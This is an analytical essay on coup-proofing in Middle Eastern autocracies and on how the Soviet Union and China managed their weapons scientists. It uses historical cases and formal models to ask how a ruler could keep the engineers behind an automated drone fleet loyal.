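Dividing an army also makes it worse at fighting wars. Before the 1973 war, Syria received several hundred new tanks from the Soviet Union. It gave them to Asad's guard and to divisions in reserve, so the troops who led the attack on Israel had older ones. The guard seems to have lost many of its new tanks in a single attack on the third day. Iraq's chief of staff said that the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

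Rival engineering teams could do similar damage by keeping discoveries to themselves. If one team finds a flaw in software that both fleets use and quietly repairs only its own copy, the other fleet stays exposed. The ruler could order the teams to share everything, but then their members would have to talk to one another, which is what he wanted to prevent.

### Several agencies and several keys

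In June 1973, the Iraqi security chief Nazim Kzar almost succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Quinlivan says he came so close because he was the regime's only security chief. Iraq then created more agencies with overlapping duties and constantly reshuffled them. One of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 members, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. In Syria, three or four security chiefs could telephone Asad directly, so no one chief controlled what he heard.

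An army threatens a ruler by acting against him, but a security agency can bring him down just by failing to do its job. Quinlivan argues that competition between agencies helps keep them active as well as loyal. Engineers pose both dangers, and a precaution against one can increase the other.

Split access is a good example. A system can require several people to approve any important command. Suppose five people hold keys:

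| Approvals the system requires | Key holders who could redirect it together | Key holders who could block every command by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers on the right always add up to six, so with five key holders the ruler can make a takeover harder only by making a strike easier. If he wanted both to require at least ten people, he would need 19 key holders. He would have to find and pay all of them, and get ten to respond whenever he needed an urgent change.

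A ruler is safer from a plot if the five people come from agencies that dislike one another, since they would find it hard to trust one another with one. But they might also refuse to approve one another's repairs out of spite.

The ruler can also have one team inspect another's code and records. This is harder than spying on soldiers, because an untrained informer can notice someone issuing ammunition at midnight, but finding a hidden instruction in software takes about as much skill as hiding it. Inspection therefore uses up scarce specialists, and in a country with only 120 of them, the inspector and the programmer may well have studied together.

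Rotation makes friendships between inspectors and programmers less likely and gives each newcomer a chance to discover what his predecessor hid. An engineer who needs 60 days to learn a system and moves every year spends about a sixth of his time learning. Rotation also teaches more people how each system works. That makes each engineer easier to replace, and therefore cheaper to keep, but it also means more people would know how to attack the system.

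Members of the Iraqi security services also had reason to be loyal because they had taken part in so much cruelty that they could not safely change sides. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison that 300 secret policemen and guards were defending, none of the defenders survived. A ruler could try to bind engineers to him in the same way, by making them help choose whom the machines arrest or kill.

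This would conflict with keeping them ignorant of what their work is for. A programmer who thinks his software finds missing children has no reason to fear that a new government would punish him. The ruler could tell him the truth after he has done the work. The programmer might then feel trapped and stay loyal, or be angry enough to sabotage the system.

### Training

Quinlivan argues that better training for officers prevents coups because a skilled officer understands how much force he would need to defeat the parallel army. He therefore wants more units in the plot and a detailed plan for all of them. This requires more messages between plotters, which gives the security agencies more chances to intercept one. A less competent officer might attempt a coup without this preparation.

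Even a good officer needs troops to take a capital, but a good engineer may need only an hour alone with the right computer. The more an engineer knows, the fewer accomplices he needs. The ruler could train people in narrow specialities so that a takeover would need several of them, but a few people would still have to understand the whole system.

Quinlivan adds that rulers try to make officers more skilled while weakening their loyalty to the officer corps. Engineers also have professional loyalties to colleagues, standards of good work and sometimes an international community of researchers. A ruler can forbid his engineers to attend conferences, but they may then fall behind on new methods of attack and defence.

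### Money that disappears with the ruler

Saudi Arabia and Iraq could pay for two armies and several security agencies out of oil revenue. Syria had less money, so it also rewarded people with licences to import goods and let security officials profit from smuggling. These rewards give officials more reason than cash does to keep the government in power, because a licence may be worthless once the government that issued it has gone, while an official can take cash abroad.

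Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, modelled why this matters. A ruler gives his security chief a budget, B. The chief spends S of it on protecting the regime and steals the rest. The regime's chance of survival is αS, where α measures how competent the security service is. If the regime falls, the chief loses a share γ of what he stole, and he keeps whatever he has hidden safely. The ruler can't see the theft. The chief does best by spending:

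S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

If this is negative, the chief spends nothing on security. For example, a fully competent service (α = 1) might have a budget of 0.6, on a scale where spending 1 would guarantee the ruler's survival. If the chief would lose everything when the ruler fell, he spends half the budget on security. If he would lose 80 percent, he spends 29 percent. If he would lose 60 percent, he steals the whole budget.

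Even a completely dependent chief steals half, because he protects the regime only to protect his loot. Dragu and Gieczewski find that where corruption is worse, the ruler spends more on security and gets less protection. They also cite East Germany, whose large security service failed for broader reasons. It had the world's largest secret police relative to its population, but when its leaders ordered the arrest of many people on 8 October 1989, local offices ignored the order.

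A ruler can check some technical spending more easily than in the model, for example by switching off the mains to see whether the backup generator starts. Checking whether engineers have searched thoroughly enough for rare weaknesses is much harder, because a system with an undiscovered flaw works normally until somebody exploits the flaw.

### How well coup-proofing works

The best evidence on parallel armies comes from De Bruin (2018), *Preventing Coups d'état*, which combines data on many countries' security forces over time with 16 case studies to examine counterbalancing, the practice of setting separate forces against one another. Coups were less likely to succeed where rulers did this, but coup attempts were no less common. Attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force, presumably because some officers saw it as a threat to their own position and wanted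 to act before it was ready.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed. His yearly risk of losing power is then 2 percent. If a second force cuts the success rate to 30 percent, the risk falls to 1.2 percent. But if the chance of an attempt rises to 6 percent in the first year, the risk that year is 1.8 percent, hardly better than before. If the chance doubles to 8 percent, the risk is 2.4 percent, and he is temporarily less safe.

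De Bruin found that counterbalancing worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and less by making it harder for forces to coordinate. This is a problem for the two-fleet plan. A presidential guardsman may fight because he expects the plotters to disband his unit. Drones have no such motive, so the few people who operate the second fleet must have a reason to resist. If they think the plotters will win, they can keep the fleet on the ground.

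Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) reports that a 2012 study by Powell found no significant link between the number of ground combat forces and either coup attempts or their success, but found that paramilitary forces reduced both. Jin also cites work by Böhmelt and Pilster which found that coups become less likely as the number of equally strong military organisations rises to two, and more likely beyond that. If that is right, a ruler with two rival teams of engineers should hesitate to add a third.

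Part of the difficulty is that rulers don't coup-proof at random. If rulers who expect a coup build more forces, the forces will seem to cause coups even when they help prevent them. If only secure rulers dare to annoy their armies by building them, the forces will look more effective than they are. Jin says there is evidence for both patterns.

Researchers also use different measures of coup-proofing. Jin tried to fix this by estimating it from several indicators, much as an exam estimates ability, which can't be observed directly, from the answers to many questions. The indicators include how many security forces a country has, whether civilians hold important cabinet posts, and whether the ruler has purged officers or cut military spending. A statistical model estimates from the data how much weight each should carry. Jin applied it to 76 countries from 1965 to 2005 and found large differences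 between types of regime and over time.

Jin classes cuts in military spending as coup-proofing, while Quinlivan classes generous funding that way. Both have a point, since money gives soldiers less reason to rebel but more means to do it. A ruler who wins his engineers' goodwill with a bigger budget and faster computers may also make them more able to act against him.

Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, is more sceptical about coup-proofing in the region Quinlivan studied. In data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, coups became rarer, but a ruler's risk of falling to one stayed constant throughout his time in office, even in coup-proofed autocracies. Albrecht thinks coup-proofing stops one coup from leading quickly to the next and gives the ruler time, but doesn't remove the underlying danger. Plotters tended to strike either soon after a change of power or when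 a ruler had been in office so long that he looked like a lame duck.

An automated regime might therefore be most vulnerable while it is replacing its army. The soldiers would know they were about to lose their position, and the engineers' system might not yet work well enough to stop them.

### Whether an outside threat makes guards loyal

In 2015, the political scientists McMahon and Slantchev argued that a grave outside threat can make a ruler's guards more loyal, because guards who overthrow him have to deal with his enemies themselves and may have weakened their own forces in the process. The guardianship dilemma would otherwise seem worst for a ruler with powerful enemies, because he needs strong guards.

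Suppose a guard commander values power at 100 and his present job at 40, and a coup has a 60 percent chance of success. If the country faces a weak enemy, it has a 95 percent chance of surviving under the present ruler and a 90 percent chance after a coup. Loyalty is then worth 38 to the commander and a coup is worth 54, so he rebels. If the enemy is strong, the chances of survival might be 60 percent under the ruler and 30 percent after a coup. Loyalty is then worth 24 and a coup 18, so he stays loyal. The stronger enemy makes both options worse, but it reduces the value of a coup more.

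This gives a ruler another reason to exaggerate foreign threats when talking to his operators. The tactic would work less well if a coup left the machines just as able to beat the enemy. Fighting within an army kills soldiers and breaks up units, but an engineer with stolen keys may capture a drone fleet undamaged.

Guards can also betray a ruler by standing aside while an uprising or a rebellion succeeds. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this is the main reason rulers fear competent armies, since such armies often survive a change of regime intact. Their officers can expect to keep their jobs under the next government, so they have little reason to risk their lives for the current one. In his model, only a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime makes a competent army loyal.

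Paine's earlier paper *Crafting the Dictator's Military* compares professional armies with armies whose members are personally tied to the ruler. The personal army has more to lose if outsiders take over, so it fights harder against an ordinary opposition and gives the ruler both loyalty and effective repression. But a strong revolutionary movement may force the ruler to choose the professional army, even though this makes a coup more likely.

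Paine's argument probably applies even more strongly to engineers than to soldiers. Almost any new government would need the people who run the electricity, payment and communication systems, so these engineers could let the ruler fall and still keep their jobs. Those who helped choose targets for the drones would have more to fear. All the engineers would have more to fear if the rebels promised to destroy the machines and imprison everyone who had built them. An opposition leader who understood this would promise to let the engineers keep their jobs.

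### Why a ruler might prefer less able subordinates

Able subordinates are more useful to a ruler but also better placed to betray him. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this trade-off between loyalty and competence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Gehlbach describes it as the first such model for autocracies. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts.

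*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a leader who doesn't know whether she is in danger and relies on an adviser to tell her. A more competent adviser judges the danger more accurately. If he secretly favours the opposition, he can tell her that she is safe when she isn't, and hope that the next leader will reward him. He takes this risk only if he is fairly sure she will fall. An adviser with poorer judgement is less sure, so he tells the truth.

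An engineer who looks for weaknesses in a ruler's drone fleet is in much the same position. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that a rival has found a way to take over the fleet. If the engineer warns the ruler, the ruler shuts the fleet down for repairs, which is expensive but keeps him in power. If there is a weakness and the engineer doesn't warn him, he loses power.

An excellent engineer judges correctly 90 percent of the time, and an ordinary one 80 percent. The ruler pays either of them $1 million, or nothing if he discovers that the engineer has lied. A quarter of engineers have secret ties to the rival, who would pay them $1.4 million after taking power. An engineer with such ties should lie if he thinks the ruler has more than a 71 percent chance of falling.

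| | Excellent engineer | Ordinary engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that there is a weakness, if he thinks he has found one | 79% | 63% |
| Would he lie if he had ties to the rival? | Yes | No |
| Chance each year that the ruler falls | 9.75% | 6% |
| Chance each year of a shutdown | 25.5% | 38% |

If the ruler could see who had ties to the rival, he would hire an excellent engineer with no such ties, and his chance of losing power would drop to 3 percent. Since he can't, he is safer with the ordinary engineer, though this leads to more shutdowns, many of them unnecessary.

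Which engineer he should hire depends on what would happen to him if he lost power. With these numbers, he should hire the ordinary one if losing power would be between about three and ten times as bad as a shutdown. If it would be worse than that, he should hire neither and keep the fleet switched off.

Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes this worse over time. A new leader is more likely to execute a predecessor who was known for repression, so a repressive leader has more to lose. She therefore chooses more loyal and less able advisers, who give her worse advice. They think this helps explain Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and note that he has appointed seven of his former bodyguards to senior government posts.

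Egorov and Sonin cite five studies that found the trade-off in practice across different settings. There are exceptions, such as Francisco Franco, who brought in able economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, long after taking power. They say this fits their theory because repression had fallen sharply by then, but an explanation given afterwards supports the theory less than a prediction would have.

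In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be and also does another job, such as running economic policy. His loyalty affects how likely the ruler is to survive. An able subordinate can expect more from a new ruler, so he has less reason to protect the present one.

For example, suppose two engineers each earn $1 million. The next ruler would pay the able one $900,000 and the ordinary one $100,000. If extra effort would raise the present ruler's chance of surviving the year by 1 percentage point, that increase is worth $1,000 to the able engineer and $9,000 to the ordinary one. If each would pay up to $5,000 to avoid the effort, only the ordinary engineer will make it.

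These models suggest different remedies. If able people betray a ruler because they can tell when he is weak, he should hide his weaknesses from them, which is difficult when their job is to find weaknesses. If they betray him because the next ruler would want them, he can make them less attractive to that ruler, perhaps by involving them in his crimes.

Neither remedy deals with a subordinate who wants to rule. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to replace him. An engineer with enough access might be in the same position, and he would not need a rival to reward him.

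### When one mistake reaches every machine

Rulers have often been able to live with mediocre staff because one person's mistake affects only a small part of the state. Suppose a ruler has 200 police chiefs and each has a 5 percent chance of a serious blunder in any month. He can expect about ten blunders a month, mostly in different towns. If a mediocre engineer has a 5 percent chance each month of disabling the whole drone fleet with a faulty update, the average loss is also 5 percent of the force. But the police chiefs will almost never all fail in the same month, whereas a single faulty update would leave the ruler with no drones, and an opponent who was ready for that could win.

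If the chance of such a failure is 5 percent a month, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 percent. With an able engineer who makes this kind of mistake in 1 percent of monthly updates, the yearly chance is 11 percent.

The ruler can reduce the danger by installing each update on a few machines first. If this catches nine out of ten mistakes, the mediocre engineer's chance of disabling the fleet during the year falls to about 6 percent, which is lower than the able engineer's chance without the precaution. Good procedures can therefore make up for a lot of mediocrity, but someone able has to design them. Testing also takes time, and the ruler may need to update all the drones the same night if rebels have found a way to blind them.

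Testing is also better at catching accidents than sabotage, because a saboteur can write an instruction that does nothing until a certain date. Mediocre staff make sabotage harder to recognise even after it happens. Suppose saboteurs cause failures in 1 percent of updates. If honest mistakes spoil another 1 percent, half of all failures are sabotage, and each is worth investigating closely. If honest mistakes spoil another 5 percent, only one failure in six is sabotage. Investigators would then spend most of their time on honest mistakes, and a saboteur could plausibly claim to have made one.

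A ruler can weigh loyalty against ability differently for each post. A dull but loyal person can guard a gate or look after a generator, where mistakes will usually affect only one site. The people who write the central software and approve changes to it can damage every machine at once, so the ruler most needs ability there. They could also most easily turn the machines on him. He could pair each able engineer with a loyal supervisor, but a supervisor who can't follow the work will catch only crude betrayals, and one who can follow it is another able person the ruler has to trust.

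## How the Soviet Union managed its scientists, and why some dissented

Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's security chief, ran the Soviet atomic bomb project without knowing any physics. When he watched the first experimental reactor start up in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was running. At another plant, he asked a scientist how he could tell the metal in front of him was plutonium. The scientist told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria answered that someone could have heated it. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, tells both stories in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

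Beria dealt with his ignorance partly by placing a secret policeman in every nuclear plant as a kind of deputy director. He could also compare the scientists' work with a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet spies had obtained. The first Soviet bomb copied the American design. Shamberg (2001) says in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that Stalin and his aides wanted that design because they did not completely trust their own scientists. When the bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, Beria asked a physicist who had watched American tests in the Pacific whether it looked the same. A ruler whose engineers built something new could not check their work this way.

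The Soviet atomic bomb project had about 1,000 people in early 1945 and more than 600,000 by 1951. Most mined uranium or put up buildings. About 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the nuclear material, and far fewer understood how a bomb worked.

### Rewards and threats

Stalin met Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet atomic bomb project, for an hour in January 1946. Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion* (1946) record Stalin's view that Soviet scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived. He said the state could enable several thousand people to live well and several thousand more to live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. At the meeting, the leaders also wondered whether four prominent physicists were really working for the good of the country.

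Stalin kept his promise after the 1949 test. Shamberg reports that Yulii Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, received a million rubles, the best Soviet car, a mansion and a furnished country house. The money alone equalled about 130 years' pay at the average wage, which was then about 640 rubles a month. Khariton's deputies got less money, the second-best car and only a country house. The government made 33 people Heroes of Socialist Labour, its highest civilian honour, and gave lesser orders to about 800 others. Even among the 100,000 or so people in the laboratory and plants, fewer than one in a hundred would have received one of these awards.

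The government also rewarded Khariton by giving his children the right to a free education, which every Soviet child already had. Shamberg, who knew some of the families, explains that Jewish scientists had asked for this clause. In 1949 it was almost impossible for a Jewish student to enter a good university. Under the document, directors had to admit these children if they passed the entrance examination. The government was rewarding its scientists with an exemption from its own discrimination, which it could grant without spending anything and which no foreign employer could have matched.

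In November 1937, Stalin's secret police executed Lev Shubnikov, a leading low-temperature physicist aged 36, on false charges of treason. Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* (2010) dates Stalin's regard for physicists to the early 1940s, when he learned of the American bomb project.

The threats continued alongside the rewards. When a uranium enrichment plant in the Urals kept breaking down, Beria gave its specialists three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread for prison. The threat made them work harder, and they got the plant working after consulting other chemists and replacing some of the machinery. But it could still enrich uranium to only 75 percent, and the next bomb needed 94 percent, so a second plant had to enrich the uranium further.

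Participants also told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed. If it succeeded, those due to be shot would become Heroes of Socialist Labour, those due for long prison sentences would get the next highest medal, and so on. Khariton repeated the story, citing veterans who had overheard conversations about it. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that nobody had ever found such a list and that he doubted it existed. Even if he is right, the rumour would have frightened the scientists as much as a real list.

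Beria's representatives also collected denunciations. At a banquet in the late 1940s, one of them told Khariton how many letters he received denouncing him, and added that he believed none of them. Khariton was Jewish and had studied at Cambridge, his father had been exiled by Lenin, and his mother lived in Jerusalem. Any of these facts could have ruined him, so he would have understood the remark as both a kindness and a warning.

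### Closed cities

In 1946 the government chose the small town of Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow, for its main weapons laboratory. It fenced off 215 square kilometres, posted military guards and removed the town from all maps. Residents could not mention its old name. The town had several code names over the years, the best known being Arzamas-16. Shamberg lists eight other closed cities with major nuclear work.

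Secrecy was nearly as strict inside the laboratory as around it. Even top-secret orders called the bomb a "rocket engine" and plutonium "heavy fuel", and people did not know what the group next door was working on. In August 1953, the Soviet prime minister announced that the country had a hydrogen weapon. A manager in the laboratory's design department, who was leaning on the bomb without realising it, complained to colleagues that there must be another secret centre somewhere, since nobody had told them about the weapon.

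Kurchatov alone received all the intelligence from abroad. He passed some of it to Khariton and a few others, and let most scientists think the results came from another Soviet group or from his own intuition. In 1948 the government set up two groups to study a hydrogen bomb and showed American material to only one of them. The other, under the physicist Igor Tamm, included the young Andrei Sakharov, who thought of the design that the manager was relying on.

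A closed city made it hard for scientists to leave or to talk to outsiders. It also put the people who knew most about the bomb to work together in one small town, with few other people to talk to, which is a poor way to stop them from organising. Stalin may have thought the risk worth taking because a few dozen physicists had no troops and were fenced in by armed guards.

The Soviet police also ran prison design bureaus, called sharashki, where arrested scientists and engineers worked under guard. Vladimir Petlyakov led a team of prisoners that designed the Pe-2 bomber, and the authorities freed him in 1940. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of the planes. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* also describes a listening device by Leon Theremin, inventor of the electronic instrument named after him. Soviet agents hid the device in a gift to the American ambassador, and it transmitted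 from the embassy for years.

Prisoners could design bombers because a test flight shows whether a design works, and because a successful design might earn them their freedom. They also never had to fly the bombers. A ruler who used prisoners to run a drone fleet would be giving control of the weapons to people with good reason to hate him.

### Why Stalin spared physics

In August 1948, Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics, announced at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party had approved his theories of heredity. Geneticists lost their laboratories and posts, and Soviet biology took decades to recover.

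Physics faced a similar attack. Party philosophers called relativity and quantum mechanics "idealistic", which in Soviet philosophy meant that the theories denied the reality of matter. They also accused physicists who used the theories of disloyalty. But nobody could design a nuclear bomb without them. Vizgin (1999) shows in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* that physicists used the need for their work on the bomb as a "nuclear shield" to save their subject from the fate of biology.

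Stalin cancelled a conference planned for March 1949 that was meant to do to physics what the 1948 meeting had done to biology. He reportedly told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, since they could always shoot them later. The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a review of Holloway's book, connects the remark with the conference, while Lateral connects it with Beria's excessive bullying of the scientists. In either case, the remark fits the physicists' position, since they were safe for as long as Stalin needed them.

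The bomb project also protected individual scientists. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Sarov, openly defended genetics against Lysenko, and a party group came to investigate. Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed Altshuler. Beria asked whether he really needed him, Khariton said yes, and Altshuler stayed. Hargittai, a historian of science, adds that the project protected its Jewish physicists between 1948 and 1953, when Stalin's campaign against Jews was at its worst.

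In late 1945 Pyotr Kapitsa, one of only two scientists on the committee in charge of the Soviet atomic bomb project, wrote to Stalin that Beria, who headed the committee, was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. He asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. Kapitsa left the project, and in 1946 he lost the institute he had founded, but he continued his research in a laboratory at his country house. A geneticist who had written such a letter might have died in a camp. Kapitsa's fame may have protected him, but it did not give him any say over who ran the project.

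In *Stalin's great science*, Kojevnikov (2004) describes the arrangement between Soviet experts and politicians as a pact that helped build the state. The pact later eroded, which he thinks weakened the regime from within.

### Two letters

Stalin died in March 1953, and the government shot Beria that December. On 11 October 1955, a large group of scientists sent the party leadership a 21-page criticism of Lysenko. Others added their own letters, and about 300 people signed in all, including physicists from the weapons project. *Letter of Three Hundred*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, says the campaign contributed to Lysenko's resignation as head of the agricultural academy in 1956. But Nikita Khrushchev, the new leader, liked Lysenko's promises of bigger harvests, and Lysenko got the post back for a while in 1961.

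The scientists had complained privately to the leadership about bad science, but the next famous letter was about one man's detention. In February 1968, the authorities put Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a mathematician and dissident, in a psychiatric hospital. Ninety-nine mathematicians signed a letter of protest, which soon reached the foreign press. Seven of the signers held the Lenin Prize, according to JTA's *Soviet Mathematicians Protest Incarceration of Jewish Colleague*. Esenin-Volpin got out within a few months, but his defenders suffered for protesting.

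In *Statement by D.B. Fuchs*, the mathematician Fuchs recalls fears that the authorities would crush mathematics as they had crushed biology. The most likely target was Israel Gelfand, who had signed the letter and in whose seminar most of the signatures had been collected. Nothing so drastic happened. But in *Extra-judicial political repression, '68 (2.1)* (1968), the dissidents' underground bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events* listed people who had lost their jobs or suffered other penalties for signing this and similar letters.

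Forty-six people in Novosibirsk, where the government had built a town for scientists, signed one of the other letters. The authorities punished the whole town by closing its art gallery, which had been about to show paintings by Marc Chagall. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Against those who signed letters, June 1968 (2.2)* (2013) records that two years later a court sentenced the gallery's director to eight years.

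Losing a post in the 1970s could be worse than it had been under Stalin. The mathematician Igor Shafarevich lost his university job in both periods. In a letter from Atiyah and other foreign mathematicians to the *New York Review of Books*, he recalls that the first time he could still run his own seminar without pay. The second time, the university also dismissed one of his former students because Shafarevich had attended the student's seminar. Punishing a scientist's students gives them a reason to avoid him and does not require a trial.

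### Sakharov

Sakharov twice turned down invitations to work on the atomic bomb before he joined Tamm's hydrogen bomb group in 1948. For years he did not doubt that the work was necessary. In November 1955, he went to the site of a successful test and saw birds writhing on the ground with their eyes burnt out. He wrote in his memoirs that this made him think about his responsibility.

At the banquet that followed, Sakharov proposed a toast to bombs that would explode only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Nedelin, the officer in charge of the test, answered with a dirty joke whose point was that scientists should make the weapon powerful and leave the aiming to others.

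In 1958 Sakharov published an estimate of how many people the fallout from atmospheric tests would kill. He assumed that no dose of radiation is small enough to be harmless. A tiny extra risk for each of billions of people, over the thousands of years that radioactive carbon lasts, then adds up to about 10,000 deaths for every megaton exploded:

deaths ≈ 10,000 × megatons

Sakharov campaigned for a moratorium on testing, but he went on designing bombs. In 1961 he helped build a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful ever tested. By his own rule, it would eventually kill several hundred thousand people, even though its design reduced the fallout. That year he also urged Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him in front of the other scientists to leave politics to the politicians.

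In 1962 the country's two weapons laboratories each had a similar bomb ready to test. Sakharov thought testing both would kill people needlessly. He pleaded with the minister and finally telephoned Khrushchev, but both tests went ahead. According to his memoirs, he put his head on his desk and wept. He had more success arguing for the 1963 treaty that moved American, British and Soviet tests underground.

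In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom and sent it abroad, where the *New York Times* printed it in full. The government took away his access to secret work but left him free. He gave nearly all his savings, 139,000 rubles, to a cancer hospital and other causes, so two decades of high pay had not secured his loyalty. He worked increasingly on human rights and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975.

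His colleagues did not follow him. In August 1973, *Pravda* published a letter in which 40 members of the Academy of Sciences denounced him. Khariton, who had worked closely with him for almost 20 years, was one of them. Kapitsa refused to sign.

In January 1980 the government took away Sakharov's medals and exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, for criticising the invasion of Afghanistan. But the Academy never expelled him. Expulsion would have required a secret ballot, and the Academy's leaders were apparently not sure they could win one. An academician who would sign a public letter against Sakharov under pressure might still vote in secret to keep him. Sakharov stayed in Gorky until December 1986, when the new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, telephoned to tell him he could come home.

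### Why some scientists spoke out

Bargaining power does not explain well why some scientists dissented. If it did, those the government needed most should have dissented most. But Khariton, the scientific head of the Sarov laboratory from 1946 to 1992, never broke with the government in public. And Stalin needed his physicists most between 1945 and 1949, when they said very little about anything except physics.

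Bargaining power is better at explaining what happened to scientists after they spoke. Altshuler kept his job because Khariton needed him. Sakharov remained free for twelve years after his essay, while the director of the Novosibirsk gallery went to prison. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Sakharov's many honours gave him a kind of protection. By then the government no longer used him as a designer, so his past services and his fame abroad must have protected him. An engineer with no public reputation could not count on such protection once the ruler had replaced him.

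Scientists' habit of arguing openly explains the letter against Lysenko fairly well, because they could see that he was wrong and were used to saying so. It also fits Sakharov, who usually argued that the government was breaking its own laws and agreements. But protest was not limited to scientists, since of the letters the *Chronicle* listed in 1968, one came from writers and another had 139 signatories in Ukraine. The country had more than 800,000 scientific workers that year, and almost none of them signed anything. The 40 academicians who denounced Sakharov had the same training as he did.

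Judging by Gelfand's seminar, the meetings may have mattered more to dissent than the habit of argument did. People who meet every week to argue learn which colleagues they can trust. A mathematician asked to sign there could see who else had signed and knew them all.

Some scientists changed their minds when they learned what harm their work did. In March 1954 Kurchatov and other leading scientists warned the government that a nuclear war could end all life on earth. He came back from the 1955 test saying that such weapons must never be used, and from then on he concentrated on controlled fusion, a possible source of energy.

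However, hundreds of people saw those tests, and most of them went back to work. Many also knew about harm within the industry itself. Seven thousand prisoners helped build the enrichment plant where Beria threatened the specialists. Holloway (2004), reviewing a history of the industry in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, notes that managers neglected their workers' health and safety in the rush for results. None of this produced a protest like the one over Esenin-Volpin, whom many of the 99 mathematicians knew personally. Sakharov stayed for thirteen years after seeing the birds. His knowledge of fallout explains what he objected to, but not why he spoke up when most people with the same knowledge kept quiet.

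### Who refused to work

Nobody seems to have counted the Soviet weapons scientists who refused to work, but the known cases are few and quiet. They include Sakharov's early refusals, Kapitsa's departure and Kurchatov's move to fusion. Holloway says that some other physicists told the authorities they did not want to join. They could do this safely if they kept their reasons to themselves. No one appears to have organised a strike, and each refusal left plenty of other scientists to do the work.

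There is also no known case of a weapons scientist using a bomb, or threatening to use one, against the government. They might briefly have had the chance. Shamberg reports that the first bombs from regular production, built in 1950, stayed in storage at the Sarov laboratory, in pieces, and did not go to the armed forces. To use one, plotters would have had to assemble it, find an aircraft and get past the guards.

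Most of them also had no wish to. They thought the country needed the bomb, and after Hiroshima they blamed the Americans for starting the arms race. Sakharov never renounced his early work. In his memoirs, he still believed that the Soviet Union had needed to deter the United States and that the world was safer when more than one country had the bomb. His case shows that someone can lose faith in a government and still believe in the weapon he built for it. Belief in the weapon was more useful to Stalin than faith in his government, and scientists held that belief largely because the Americans already had the bomb.

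The clearest case of someone turning a Soviet weapon on the government came in November 1975, when Valery Sablin, the political officer of the warship *Storozhevoy*, locked up his captain and took the ship out to sea from Riga. He planned to sail to Leningrad and broadcast a call for revolution. One of the crew escaped and raised the alarm, and aircraft bombed the ship until it stopped. The government executed Sablin the following year. His job as political officer was to keep the crew loyal, but his own belief in communism led him to rebel against the Soviet leadership.

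### A bomb designer and a daily operator

Sablin could act because he was on the ship, whereas a bomb designer hands over his finished work. When the government took away Sakharov's clearance in 1968, it lost his future ideas, but thousands of finished weapons still worked and two laboratories could design more, so his departure gave him no leverage.

A drone fleet that needs new software every month differs from a bomb because its developers must keep working on it, and the people who hold its access keys would not have to assemble a weapon or find an aircraft to use it. Nedelin could tell Sakharov to leave the aiming to others because the scientists and the soldiers were different people. In an automated regime, the person who maintains the weapon might also be able to aim it. The Soviet record therefore probably understates the danger that operators would pose, although it is still good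 evidence that most people in such jobs never want to rebel.

A ruler can also check a bomb more easily than software. Beria could not identify plutonium himself, but the test in August 1949 showed him whether his scientists had done what he asked. A ruler could not rely on a test in the same way to find hidden instructions in software. Beria's system of mansions for success and prison for failure depended on knowing whether his scientists had succeeded.

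## How China managed its scientists and engineers, and why some dissented

Mao Zedong needed scientists, but he regarded many of China's leading physicists, who had trained in the West, as members of the bourgeoisie. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang 2010) reports that Mao thought the Communist Party should use such people but not fully trust them until it had reformed their thinking.

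Most of China's leading scientists had chosen to live under Communist rule. When the Nationalist government lost the civil war in 1949 and fled to Taiwan, few of them went with it. Those who stayed thought the Nationalists were corrupt and hoped the Communists would use science to make China strong. In April 1949, six months before the Communists founded their new state, the Party gave the physicist Qian Sanqiang $50,000 in cash to buy nuclear equipment in Paris.

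About 2,000 scientists returned to China from abroad between 1949 and 1956. The most valuable was Qian Xuesen, a rocket expert who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US Army revoked his security clearance on the unproven suspicion that he was a communist. For five years the American authorities kept him under surveillance and partial house arrest, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955 in exchange for American pilots whom China had captured in the Korean War.

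Wang says China started its missile programme largely because Qian Xuesen had returned from the United States. Qian became the first director of the organisation that ran it. The Party did not have to do much to win him over, since the Americans had already given him good reasons to leave.

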